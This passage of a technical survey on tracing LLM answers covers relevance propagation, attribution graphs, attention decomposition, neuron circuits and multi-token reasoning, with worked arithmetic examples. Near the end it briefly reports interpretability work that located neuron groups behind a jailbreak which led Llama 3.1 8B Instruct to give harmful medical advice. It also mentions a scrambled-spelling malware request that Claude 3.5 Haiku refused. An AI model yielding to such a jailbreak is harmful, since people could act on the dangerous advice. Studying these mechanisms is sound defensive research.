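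Yu and colleagues applied logit flow to Llama 2 7B on 889 prompts such as "Mozart's mother is", which should continue with "Maria". They describe four stages. First, MLP neurons at "Mozart" add information about him, and second, attention neurons extract attributes from it. Third, more MLP neurons enrich the result at "mother" and at the last word, and fourth, attention and MLP neurons there produce the name. The model can only select the name after "Mozart's", because its state at that point is the same whether the next word is "mother" or "father".

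Yu and colleagues then used the method to investigate mistakes on two-step questions, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". On 568 questions about people, the model gave the right name (here "Leopold") 52.3% of the time and the intermediate person (here "Maria") 42.4% of the time. In these failures, the trace showed a stronger influence from the late layers at "mother", where the model had already worked out "Maria". When later positions copy that information, it raises the score of "Maria" more than that of "Leopold". They modified four models so that lower layers could receive the output of higher ones, and accuracy improved on five reasoning datasets. This fits the diagnosis, although the extra computation might have helped for other reasons.

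### A rule that conserves the score

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sets the output's relevance equal to its score, then passes that relevance back one layer at a time, using a separate rule for each kind of operation. It was originally used to find which pixels an image classifier had relied on. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers to measure the relevance of attention heads, tracing relevance back only as far as the heads.

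The basic rule is for a linear layer, which computes each output *zⱼ* as a weighted sum of inputs *xᵢ*. If output *j* has relevance *Rⱼ*, then input *i* receives

*Rᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* (*xᵢwᵢⱼ* / *zⱼ*) · *Rⱼ*

Each input's share of an output's relevance is thus its share of the output's value. To prove that this rule satisfies conservation, we add up what all the inputs receive and change the order of the sums:

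Σ*ᵢ* *Rᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* (*Rⱼ* / *zⱼ*) · Σ*ᵢ* *xᵢwᵢⱼ*

If the layer has no bias, the inner sum is *zⱼ* by definition. It cancels the denominator and leaves Σ*ⱼ* *Rⱼ*, which is the total relevance the layer started with.

For example, suppose the inputs are 2 and 3, and the outputs are 1·2 + 2·3 = 8 and 2·2 − 1·3 = 1, with relevances 4 and 1. The first input receives (2/8)·4 + (4/1)·1 = 5, and the second receives (6/8)·4 − (3/1)·1 = 0. The total is still 5. The smaller output is the difference between two larger numbers, 4 and 3, so the rule splits its relevance of 1 into +4 and −3. These shares can become very large when an output is close to zero, so in practice LRP adds a small constant to the denominator to limit them.

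With a bias *bⱼ*, the inner sum is *zⱼ* − *bⱼ*, and the fraction *bⱼ*/*zⱼ* of the relevance doesn't reach any input. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, note that counting the bias as an extra neuron whose value is always 1 restores conservation. The trace then ends at a constant, as it does at part D.

### Normalisation, products and attention

For a linear layer without a bias, LRP gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient. If every operation in a transformer were linear, an ordinary backward pass would therefore produce the whole trace. Nonlinear operations break conservation in different ways, and the LRP rules restore it mostly by treating part of the operation as a constant.

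Normalisation is the simplest case. Doubling every entry of a vector leaves its normalised version unchanged, so the products of inputs and gradients must add up to zero, whatever the output is. In the earlier example, where the components wrote (6, 0) and (0, 8), these products are 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero instead of the answer's 0.6. If the length is frozen when the gradients are computed, the products sum to 0.6 again.

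Products have the opposite problem. Each MLP neuron in a Llama model multiplies two numbers computed from the stream, a gate and a value. If these are 3 and 4, multiplying each by its gradient gives 12 to both, so the trace hands back 24 points for an output of 12. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, list rules that deal with these cases and the remaining ones:

| Operation | Rule in RelP | Rule in AttnLRP, where it differs |
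|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | freeze the denominator | |
| SiLU or GELU | freeze the factor that multiplies the input | |
| Gate times value | give half to each | |
| Attention weights times values | freeze the weights, give everything to the values | give half to the weights and half to the values |

The choice for attention matters most, because frozen weights leave the S-inhibition heads without credit for directing the name movers to "Mary". AttnLRP passes half of the relevance to the attention weights, and from there through the softmax to the queries and keys. As Arras and colleagues explain, it treats the softmax by multiplying inputs by gradients. If *Rⱼ* is the relevance of attention weight *aⱼ*, the corresponding input *sⱼ* of the softmax receives

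*sⱼ* · (*Rⱼ* − *aⱼ* · Σ*ₖ* *Rₖ*)

Suppose a head's softmax inputs are 2 for "Mary" and 0 for "John", which gives attention weights of 0.881 and 0.119. If the weight on "Mary" has a relevance of 4 and the other has none, the input for "Mary" receives 2 · (4 − 0.881 · 4), or about 0.95, and the other 3.05 is lost. Arras and colleagues justify the loss by noting that a softmax gives positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output behaves like a bias. But if the input for "Mary" were 6, the weight would be 0.998 and the input would receive only about 0.06 of the 4. This is the same saturation that made attribution patching overlook important queries. AttnLRP can therefore credit the S-inhibition heads in principle, but it may give them very little when nearly all of a name mover's attention is already on one token.

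Giving half to each factor is also a convention. If a network computes *abc* by multiplying *a* and *b* first, *c* gets half of the relevance and *a* gets a quarter. If it multiplies *b* and *c* first, *a* gets half and *c* gets a quarter, although the product is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that AttnLRP's product rules have this defect and can assign different relevances to the same inputs in two networks that compute the same function.

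LXT, the software library for AttnLRP, includes an example of a trace over layers and positions in *Latent Feature Attribution*. Given "I have 5 cats and 3 dogs. My cats love to play with my", Llama 3.1 8B answers "dogs". In the early layers, the relevance is on "cats", "dogs", the last word and the token that marks the start of the text. In the late layers, only the last word has any. The start token has negative relevance, so what the model stored there lowered the logit of "dogs". The library's documentation suggests that the model may use this token as a scratch pad, but one prompt can't establish that.

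Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use the rules for a different purpose, to estimate the results of activation patching. LRP can write the relevance of a component as its output times a coefficient *ρ*, which plays the role of a gradient. RelP puts *ρ* in place of the gradient in attribution patching:

RelP estimate = (output in the contrast run − output in the clean run) · *ρ*

On the indirect-object task, RelP's estimates agreed with patching better than gradient estimates did. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs than for MLP outputs and the residual stream. RelP does not help with backups that are switched off. In the clean run of the four-part network, *ρ* is 2 for part A, so RelP overestimates A's effect just as the gradient does.

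### Sending the unembedding backwards

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) passes back a direction instead of a score. It starts with the unembedding column for the answer, *u*(Mary), which direct logit attribution would use for every component. At each layer on the way back, it adds the directions that the layer's heads and neurons would turn into *u*(Mary). The result at each point is called the "effective target". A component's total contribution, both direct and through later components, is the dot product of what it wrote and the effective target at that point. In the four-part network, the effective target is 1 for anything B writes and 2 for anything A writes, because B doubles it. A wrote 1, so its contribution is 2. One backward pass gives the targets for the whole model, and scoring each component then takes one dot product.

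The other change lets users set how much of the score goes through each path. Values and the value side of the MLP neurons carry content, while queries, keys and gates control where the content goes or how much of it passes. By default, Jantsch and colleagues send half the score through content and half through control, with a quarter each for queries and keys. AttnLRP's halving gives the same fractions, so with these settings the method seems close to AttnLRP in another form. Their main comparison doesn't include AttnLRP, so it can't show whether the new method improves on it.

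The method performed well against those that Jantsch and colleagues did include. They ranked the words of each prompt, then scored the ranking by how well Llama 3.1 8B kept the right answer when they blanked out all but the top words, minus how well it kept the answer without those words. On film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, the method scored 30.2 and the next best scored 11.9. On questions about a passage of text, it scored 74.8, only slightly above the 72.4 from averaging attention weights. Information flow routes scored −4.3 on a set of factual statements, below the 8.6 of a random ranking. Ferrando and Voita designed the routes to select connections, not to rank words, but the low score is also consistent with their method not taking into account which answer is being explained.

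For heads and neurons on the indirect-object task, ranking by activation size scored 92.9, while the new method scored only 86.9. Jantsch and colleagues attribute this partly to explaining one logit at a time, which misses components that help "Mary" by lowering the logits of other names. They also patched all 1,024 attention heads on 200 of these prompts. The trace's contributions correlated at 0.80 with the patching effects, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, mostly because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was close to random. This is good evidence that the trace finds the heads that matter on this task, but not that the contributions it assigns are causal effects.

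The method loses about 2.3% of the relevance in each layer because it handles the softmax as AttnLRP does. At the input, the total relevance differed from the logit by 0.73 on a normalised scale where 0 is a perfect match. Multiplying inputs by gradients gave a difference of 1.01, about what one would expect if normalisation had reduced the total to zero. Jantsch and colleagues also varied how the relevance was split between content and control, and found that rankings of words were best with 50% to 70% going through content, while rankings of components were best with only about 20%.

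### Shares and effects in the four-part network

The four-part network has no softmax, so it loses none of the score. In the clean run, the proximity formula and LRP both assign 2/3 of the score to B and 1/3 to D, then pass B's whole share to A. The shares sum to 1 at every stage, first across B and D, then across A and D.

| Part | Share of the clean score | Fall in score when set to its contrast value, as a share of 3 |
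|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| B | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| C | 0 | −1/2 |
| D | 1/3 | 0 |

A's share of the score is 2 points, but removing A has an effect of only 0.5. B's direct attribution also fails to predict the effect of removing B. A better rule for dividing the score would not change this, because C wrote nothing in this run and so had no score to pass back.

Conservation also permits divisions that are plainly wrong, such as giving B, C and D a third each. Achtibat and colleagues accept that many divisions satisfy conservation, but they also ask that a rule approximate the function it explains. Conservation ensures that a trace neither loses points nor counts them twice, as happened with normalisation and with products, but it does not show causal effect.

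Tracing the contrast run as well would reveal the backup. In that run, C receives 3/5 of the score of 2.5, D receives 2/5 and A receives nothing. Comparing the two traces shows that C gained 1.5 points when B lost 2, but this requires a second run with a changed input to A.

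## Graphs of features and neurons behind a single answer

A trace can give every attention head and MLP layer its correct share of the score without explaining what the model did. For example, it might show that an MLP layer in GPT-2 small contributed 2 points to the logit of "Mary", but not what the layer computed, because the same layer does unrelated work on other prompts. MYCIN's HOW command printed rules that a physician could read and dispute. To get similar steps from a transformer, researchers trace through much smaller parts, hoping that each has a single meaning.

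Individual neurons are hard to use as the units of a trace because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A suspected reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) therefore traced answers through learned features instead. Their method produces an attribution graph for a single prompt. The graph's nodes are mostly the features active on that prompt, and its edges show how much each node contributed to the others and to the answer.

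### Features that stand in for the MLP layers

The features belong to a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated output of that MLP layer and of every later one. With *xₗ* for the residual vector at layer *l*,

*aₗ* = JumpReLU(W_enc · *xₗ*)

imitated output of MLP *l* = Σ*ₖ* W_dec(*k* → *l*) · *aₖ*, over all layers *k* up to *l*

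Here *aₗ* lists the activations of the features at layer *l*, and W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices. JumpReLU returns its input if the input is above a threshold and zero otherwise. Training pushes the imitated outputs towards the real ones and penalises using many features at once, so nearly all features are zero on any token. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. The largest for a small 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token.

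A simpler design would train a separate transcoder for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two designs on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should continue with "Denmark". With separate transcoders, the graph contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version needed only features in layer 1. Shorter chains are easier to read, and a missing link is less likely to cut a trace short. However, the model may actually use the longer chain. The separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph hides.

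Ameisen and colleagues replace all the MLP outputs with the imitated ones and leave attention unchanged. They call the result the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy tokens by using only those that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Even so, a substitute that gives a different answer this often can't reliably explain a particular answer.

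Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each real MLP output and the transcoder's imitation of it, and add that difference back as a constant error term. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation denominators. The local model then produces exactly the same logits as the original. The error terms guarantee this match however bad the transcoder is, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

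### Edges, influence and pruning

An attribution graph has four types of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each position, the error terms and the output logits. With everything else frozen, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. The input to a feature, before its threshold, is therefore a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. For a source feature *s* and a target *t*,

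edge from *s* to *t* = *aₛ* · *w*(*s* → *t*)

where *aₛ* is the activation of the source and *w* is the amount by which one unit of it raises the target's input. The weight *w* includes every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, but no route through another feature. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 onto a later feature, so its edge is 2. If the later feature also receives 1.5 from another feature and −0.5 from an error term, its input is 3.

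The edges into a node always add up to its input, so the graph satisfies conservation at each step. An edge covers only one step, however, and a feature may affect the answer mainly through others. To measure its influence over all paths, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total of the absolute values entering the same target. If *N* is the matrix of these shares, then *N*² gives the strength of all two-step paths, *N*³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. Total influence is

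*N* + *N*² + *N*³ + … = (*I* − *N*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. To check this, multiply the series by *I* − *N*. Every term except the first cancels, leaving *N*, and (*I* − *N*)⁻¹*N* equals the right-hand side.

For example, suppose a logit receives 6 from one feature and −2 from another. Their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. If the word "Digital" supplied three quarters of the input to the first feature, the word's influence on the logit through that feature is 0.75 · 0.75, or about 0.56. Because influence ignores signs, a feature that lowers the logit can rank above one that raises it. LRP would divide the logit of 4 into shares of 1.5 and −0.5. When all the edges are positive, as in the clean run of the four-part network, the two methods agree that A and B each have an influence of 2/3 and D has 1/3.

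Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning keeps the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the total influence on the logits, and then the edges that carry about 98% of the influence left in the graph. This usually removes about nine in ten nodes and leaves one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand. When they raised the node threshold from its default to 95%, the graph for one prompt grew from 55 nodes to 236.

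### How a model completes an acronym

Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The graph for this answer has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features active on each word promote features for writing its first letter in the right position, such as "say D_" for a D in first position. These letter features promote a "say DAG" feature and also have direct edges to the "DAG" logit. Other features represent that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that the N is already written.

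People label the features by looking at the texts on which each is most active and the tokens it promotes. They also group the features. Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues merged the three into one "supernode". They tried several automatic grouping methods but found none that covered all the cases they needed.

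To test the graph, the researchers changed features in the original model and checked whether the effects matched the graph's edges. They usually set a group of features to the negative of its normal activation. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its first letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_", both consistent with the graph. Suppressing "say _A" had only a minor effect on the answer, but the effect became clear when they set its features to −5 times their normal activation.

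Such strong interventions can show that a feature acts in the predicted direction, but not that it contributed the predicted amount. The experimenters also chose, for each group, the range of layers where the intervention most reduced the answer's logit. Some of the agreement is also automatic, because with attention frozen, a direct edge describes a linear effect that the intervention is almost certain to reproduce. The real test is therefore whether an effect carries on to a third feature and then to the answer.

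A graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 passed a more specific test of this kind. In the graph, one path works out the last digit, while two others estimate the size of the sum with different precision. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the features for a sum ending in 5 weakened, but those for its approximate size were mostly unaffected. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. If it had likewise added 6 to 6 when they suppressed the features for the 9, it would have answered 92, but it answered 91. The graph correctly identified separate paths but didn't fully predict what the model would do when one failed.

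### Influence compared with ablation

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs' predictions on 20 prompts by ablating every feature in turn and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence along all paths to the answer predicted the change better than its direct edge to the answer, and both predicted it better than the size of the feature's activation. This favours backward traces over direct logit attribution, since the improvement came from following the score through intermediate features.

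For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the effect of ablation was 0.72. This is fairly strong evidence that the graphs identify which features affect which others. But the experimenters froze the attention weights, so the correlation leaves out any effect through queries and keys. It also compares only the sizes of effects, since influence has no sign.

A more demanding test made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model and compared how their internal states responded. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but their normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences then accumulated from layer to layer. The responses differed most in size, and larger transcoders did worse than smaller ones. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is responsible, because the original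 model rescales a change and the local replacement model doesn't.

The graph is therefore most reliable for neighbouring steps, but explaining an answer usually requires a chain of them. The successful case studies reduce this concern, but they tested coarse claims about groups of features. Ameisen and colleagues describe the graphs as a source of hypotheses, each of which needs an experiment to test it.

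### Answers the graphs do not explain

Some graphs leave out the most important step. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph correctly traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model copied that word and not another. The model probably used induction, in which an attention head at the second "Aunt" attends to the word that came after an earlier "Aunt". Researchers had already explained this step in small attention-only models, but freezing the attention weights removes it from the graph.

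The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Haiku answers "B", the option with 1945, and the graph traces this to the letter B in the list of options. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues found features that seem to mark correct answers, and experiments showed that they mattered, but the graph didn't show how they directed attention to B.

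Error terms cause a different gap. Nothing enters an error node, so a trace that reaches one stops there. In an example graph, only 61% of the influence on the answer began at the words of the prompt, and the rest began at error nodes. With separate transcoders for each layer, only 37% began at the words. The problem is worse for unusual text. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and Haiku refused, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

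The graphs also omit inactive features, even when an answer depends on those features being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when a question is about a familiar person. An explanation of a confident wrong answer has to include what switched the "can't answer" features off. Part C of the four-part network is also inactive on the clean run, so it is missing from that graph. If one adds C by hand, the graph shows that B lowered C's input by 2, enough to keep it off. Choosing which inactive part to add is easy in a network of four parts, but harder in a transcoder, which has tens of millions of inactive features on every prompt.

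To find the relevant features, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, "Michael Batkin". They focused on features active on at least one prompt of each pair, including those active on only one. This in effect brings back the contrast run, and someone again has to choose a good contrast.

Another difficulty is that features can be more specific than the steps people want to name. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, so the label "say 'during'" would cover a group of narrower features that changes from prompt to prompt. Larger transcoders tended to have even narrower features.

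### Tracing why a head attends where it does

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention. Before the softmax, a head's attention score for a pair of positions is a product of the two residual vectors, with a fixed matrix W_QK between them. If each vector is a sum of features, multiplying out the product gives one term for every pair of features:

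score = Σ*ₘ* Σ*ₙ* *qₘ* · *kₙ* · (*vₘ* · W_QK · *vₙ*) + bias and error terms

Here *qₘ* is the activation of feature *m* at the position that is attending, *kₙ* is the activation of feature *n* at the position it may attend to, and *vₘ* and *vₙ* are the directions in which those features write. Unlike the trace of a head's output, this decomposition divides credit among pairs of features, so it doesn't have to split a product between its two factors. The resulting list is much longer, since 200 active features at each position make 40,000 pairs.

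Explaining an edge also requires knowing which attention heads carried it. The number of possible routes between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a route can go through any one head or bypass them all at each layer, so three layers allow 13³, or 2,197, combinations, even before counting token positions. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. They take the features from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild the residual stream from a few active features. The part of an edge that passes through attention then splits exactly into one term per head. But the steps through MLP layers are no longer linear, so edges that pass through them may apply only very close to the prompt under study.

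The method supplies much of the missing explanation for "Aunt Sally". The heads that copy "Sally" attend to it partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads, active earlier at "Sally", had moved information there from "Aunt", because features for first names match features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". Kamath and colleagues reversed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the input to the copying heads' attention. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested other typical names for an aunt.

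They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads to get this result. They suspect that other heads compensated, as in the Hydra effect. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions. So self-repair complicates experiments on attention as well as on a component's output.

The method also confirmed the role of the "correct answer" features in the multiple-choice question. Heads at the end of the prompt attend to positions where these features are active, and more strongly when the context calls for a choice. Weakening the features on option B and adding them to A or C shifted the model's answer accordingly. Kamath and colleagues thus filled the gap left by frozen attention, but another remains one step further back, where error nodes hide the inputs from the question. How the model determines that 1945 is correct is therefore still unclear.

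In another case, Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and others do so when they clash. The researchers had instead expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one, only in the inputs to these heads' attention, changed the answer from yes to no. With frozen attention, the two prompts' graphs had shown similar inputs from "banana" leading to opposite answers for no apparent reason.

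A token's attention weight depends on the other tokens' attention scores as well as its own. Suppose "Sally" has a score of 5 and 15 other tokens have scores of 0. "Sally" then gets 91% of the weight. If one of the other tokens also scores 5, the weight on "Sally" falls to 48%, although every term in its own score is the same. Explaining the weight therefore also requires explaining why the other positions scored low. Kamath and colleagues can calculate those scores too, but people have to search them for the important ones. The method also doesn't fully account for word order, which would matter if the text named several aunts.

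*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for features directly in query and key spaces. It divides each attention score among these features and measures how much of the score they leave unexplained.

### Using the model's own neurons

Arora and colleagues question whether tracing needs learned features. Earlier comparisons had found neurons a poor basis for circuits, but many of them treated each entry of an MLP layer's output vector as a neuron. Arora and colleagues instead use the activations inside the layer, just before the matrix that produces its output. On a subject-verb agreement task, this made circuits about 100 times smaller, and with RelP attribution they were as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. A plausible reason is that the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes concepts more likely to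 line up with individual neurons than with entries of the output vector, which no similar operation singles out.

Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders performed better than neurons, but selected the neurons by the size of their activation. Arora and colleagues object that a fair comparison would select neurons by attribution. Their own comparison used sparse autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether neurons are as good as cross-layer transcoders.

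To connect two neurons, Arora and colleagues use the RelP rules to calculate how much of the target's activation came from the source. They then convert this into points of the answer:

flow = (amount the source supplied / target's activation) · target's attribution to the answer

If a source supplied 3 of the 6 units of a target's activation, and the target contributed 2 points to the answer, the flow along the edge is 1 point.

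An edge can represent a total effect, which includes paths through neurons in between, or only the direct effect. In the four-part network, the total edges from A to the answer and from B to the answer are both 2. These are the same 2 points, so a graph with both edges counts them twice. The direct edge from A to the answer is zero, so with direct edges the only path from A to the answer goes through B. Arora and colleagues calculate direct edges by blocking the gradient at the MLP layers in between, and on the agreement task these edges gave more faithful circuits than total edges did.

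A graph of neurons needs no error terms, because the model's own neurons produce the MLP outputs exactly. It still takes attention weights as given, so it wouldn't make "Aunt Sally" any less puzzling. Arora and colleagues also removed 12 neurons by hand because those neurons were active on every dataset and at many token positions. Like part D, such neurons can contribute to the score without revealing anything about the particular question.

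### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Anthropic's researchers used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model could get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could rely on a memorised link between the two cities. The graph suggested that Haiku takes both steps. Features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin".

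Arora and colleagues repeated the study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using neurons instead of features. They asked the model "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and traced back from the sum of the five highest logits. They kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of this sum, which left 257. They picked 23 of these whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into the six groups from Anthropic's study.

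| Group | Neurons | Examples of what the neurons respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | the word in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | the word in English or several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | capitals, in contexts that call for one |
| Say Austin | 3 | among others, words ending in "un" |

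Some of these neurons fit their group only loosely. A neuron that responds mainly to Houston can help represent Dallas, but its description alone wouldn't suggest this. The researchers also knew which groups they were looking for when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons, so the match with Anthropic's categories is weaker evidence than it appears.

The steering tests are better evidence. Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 chosen for that group. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as one would expect if the model first identifies the state and then looks up its capital. Steering four of the other groups also changed the top answer in ways that fitted their labels.

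The "state" group was the exception, because no change to its six neurons altered the model's top answer, even though their attributions had passed the threshold. Other components may have compensated, or the model may connect Dallas with Texas without the word "state". The important "state" neurons may also have been among the 234 that the researchers left out. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

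Arora and colleagues tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group on all 50 questions in their dataset to find out whether the circuit was specific to Dallas. They could change the top answer from the capital to the state on most questions by scaling the neuron's activation between zero and twice its normal value. For Dallas, this would mean answering "Texas" instead of "Austin". Llama 2 7B made the same kind of mistake when it named "Maria" as the spouse of Mozart's mother.

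The choice of score affects what these graphs can show. If the score is the sum of the top five tokens' logits, and "Austin" and "Dallas" are both among them, a neuron that raised the "Austin" logit by 1 and lowered the "Dallas" logit by 1 would get no credit, even though it would increase the difference between them by 2. Tracing from the logit difference would avoid this, but it would require choosing which wrong answer to compare with the right one.

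Other researchers can run the same kind of analysis on models with public weights. Ameisen and colleagues released guidance on training transcoders and their open-licence interface for exploring graphs. Arora and colleagues released their code for tracing neurons, a method that needs no transcoder because it works on the original model.

### Describing the graph automatically

A list of 257 neurons is short compared with the whole model but still too long to interpret by hand for every answer. Existing automatic descriptions of neurons don't always help. When Arora and colleagues traced two-digit sums in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found neurons that contributed almost only when the sum ended in a particular digit. The description of one neuron for sums ending in 7 mentions years in discussions of American presidents. That description fits some of the texts that activate the neuron most strongly,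 but it doesn't explain the neuron's role in addition.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, therefore describe neurons by what they do on the prompts under study. A neuron's attribution profile lists how much each earlier token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. Researchers usually look instead at the texts that activate a neuron strongly and the tokens it promotes directly, which can miss distant causes and effects. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens were enough to account for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. Among neurons in the earliest layer, the one that contributed most to a prediction was, more than half the time, at an earlier token than the one where the model made the prediction.

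ADAG then groups neurons whose profiles are similar. On each prompt, it measures the similarity of their inputs and of their outputs, sets any negative value to zero, and takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2 · (input similarity · output similarity) / (input similarity + output similarity)

Two neurons that read the same words but push the answer in opposite directions get a similarity of 0, so ADAG tends to keep them apart. With similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. When ADAG sorted the neurons from the capitals task into 16 groups, only 0.1% of pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output. But the groups overlapped heavily. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how clearly groups are separated, they scored only 0.07, rising to 0.19 with 64 groups. A person still has to choose the number of groups, and these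 scores suggest that the neurons don't fall naturally into a few distinct steps.

Language models write and test the descriptions. One model proposes several descriptions of a group based on its average profile. Another predicts the numbers in the profile from only a description and the prompts. ADAG keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real numbers. For eight groups from the capitals task, human descriptions and ADAG's predicted which words activated a group about equally well, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. ADAG's descriptions were better at predicting effects on the output, at 0.81 against 0.65 for the human descriptions.

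The comparison favours ADAG somewhat, because it chooses among its candidate descriptions by the same kind of score. The averages also hide failures such as the one for the inputs of the "say Austin" group, where the automatic description scored 0.44 and the human one 0.67. A high score means that a description predicts the attribution profile, which comes from the same frozen version of the model as the graph. If the graph attributes the answer to the wrong neurons, an accurate description of their profiles won't correct that error.

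Steering is a check that doesn't depend on the descriptions. Arora and colleagues report that ADAG also found groups of neurons responsible for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) that led Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice, and that they could influence this behaviour by steering those groups. This is a more useful test than the capitals task, where people already knew which steps to expect.

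## Tracing an answer that took many tokens to produce

In the Dallas example, "Austin" came straight after the question, so one trace could run from the answer to the prompt. Many current models write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning first. Suppose the prompt describes 3 boxes of 4 pens each, from which someone takes 2 pens. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12, and 12 − 2 = 10", then gives the answer "10". A backward trace from the answer will lead mostly to the "10" in the model's working. That trace is correct but explains little, because the model also produced the earlier "10".

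The trace ends at token embeddings. The "3" needs no further explanation because the user typed it. But "12" is in the input only because the model gave it a high logit one position earlier and then selected it, often by a random draw. Explaining "12" therefore takes a new trace that starts from that logit. The new trace can explain why "12" was likely, but not why a random draw picked it.

*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu et al., 2026) measured the problem in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The model had to follow a chain of variable assignments scattered through a long text. When it reasoned before answering, the prompt's share of the attribution fell from 19% to 7%, and the proportion of relevant prompt tokens that ranked in the top tenth fell from 26% to 9%. This pilot used a single example, so the exact figures mean little, but a drop is likely because later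 tokens depend so directly on earlier ones.

### What to explain, and how to go further back

A researcher must first choose whether to explain one token, a span such as the final answer, or the whole response. The last token is often a poor choice because it may be only the end of a name. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different passages, Pan and colleagues found 38% of the supporting text by tracing from a whole span but only 16% by tracing from the last token.

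The trace must then continue through the generated tokens. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) build a graph that divides the influence on each generated token among the prompt tokens and the earlier generated tokens, in shares that add up to 1. Multiplying the shares along each path from a prompt token to the answer, then adding up the paths, gives that prompt token's total influence. Suppose the answer "10" gets 60% of its influence from the generated token "12" and 40% from the "2" in the prompt, and "12" gets half of its influence from each of the prompt tokens "3" and "4". A single trace from the answer gives "3" and "4" nothing, but following the paths gives them 30% each and "2" the remaining 40%.

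When a model acting as an agent calls a search tool, the result enters the conversation from outside the model, so a trace through the model's activations can't connect the result to the call. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces conversations over many turns, links each result to its call with a fixed score of 1. This is a reasonable convention, but the score is assumed rather than measured.

The number of paths can double with every generated token, so following them one at a time soon becomes impossible.

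### FlashTrace

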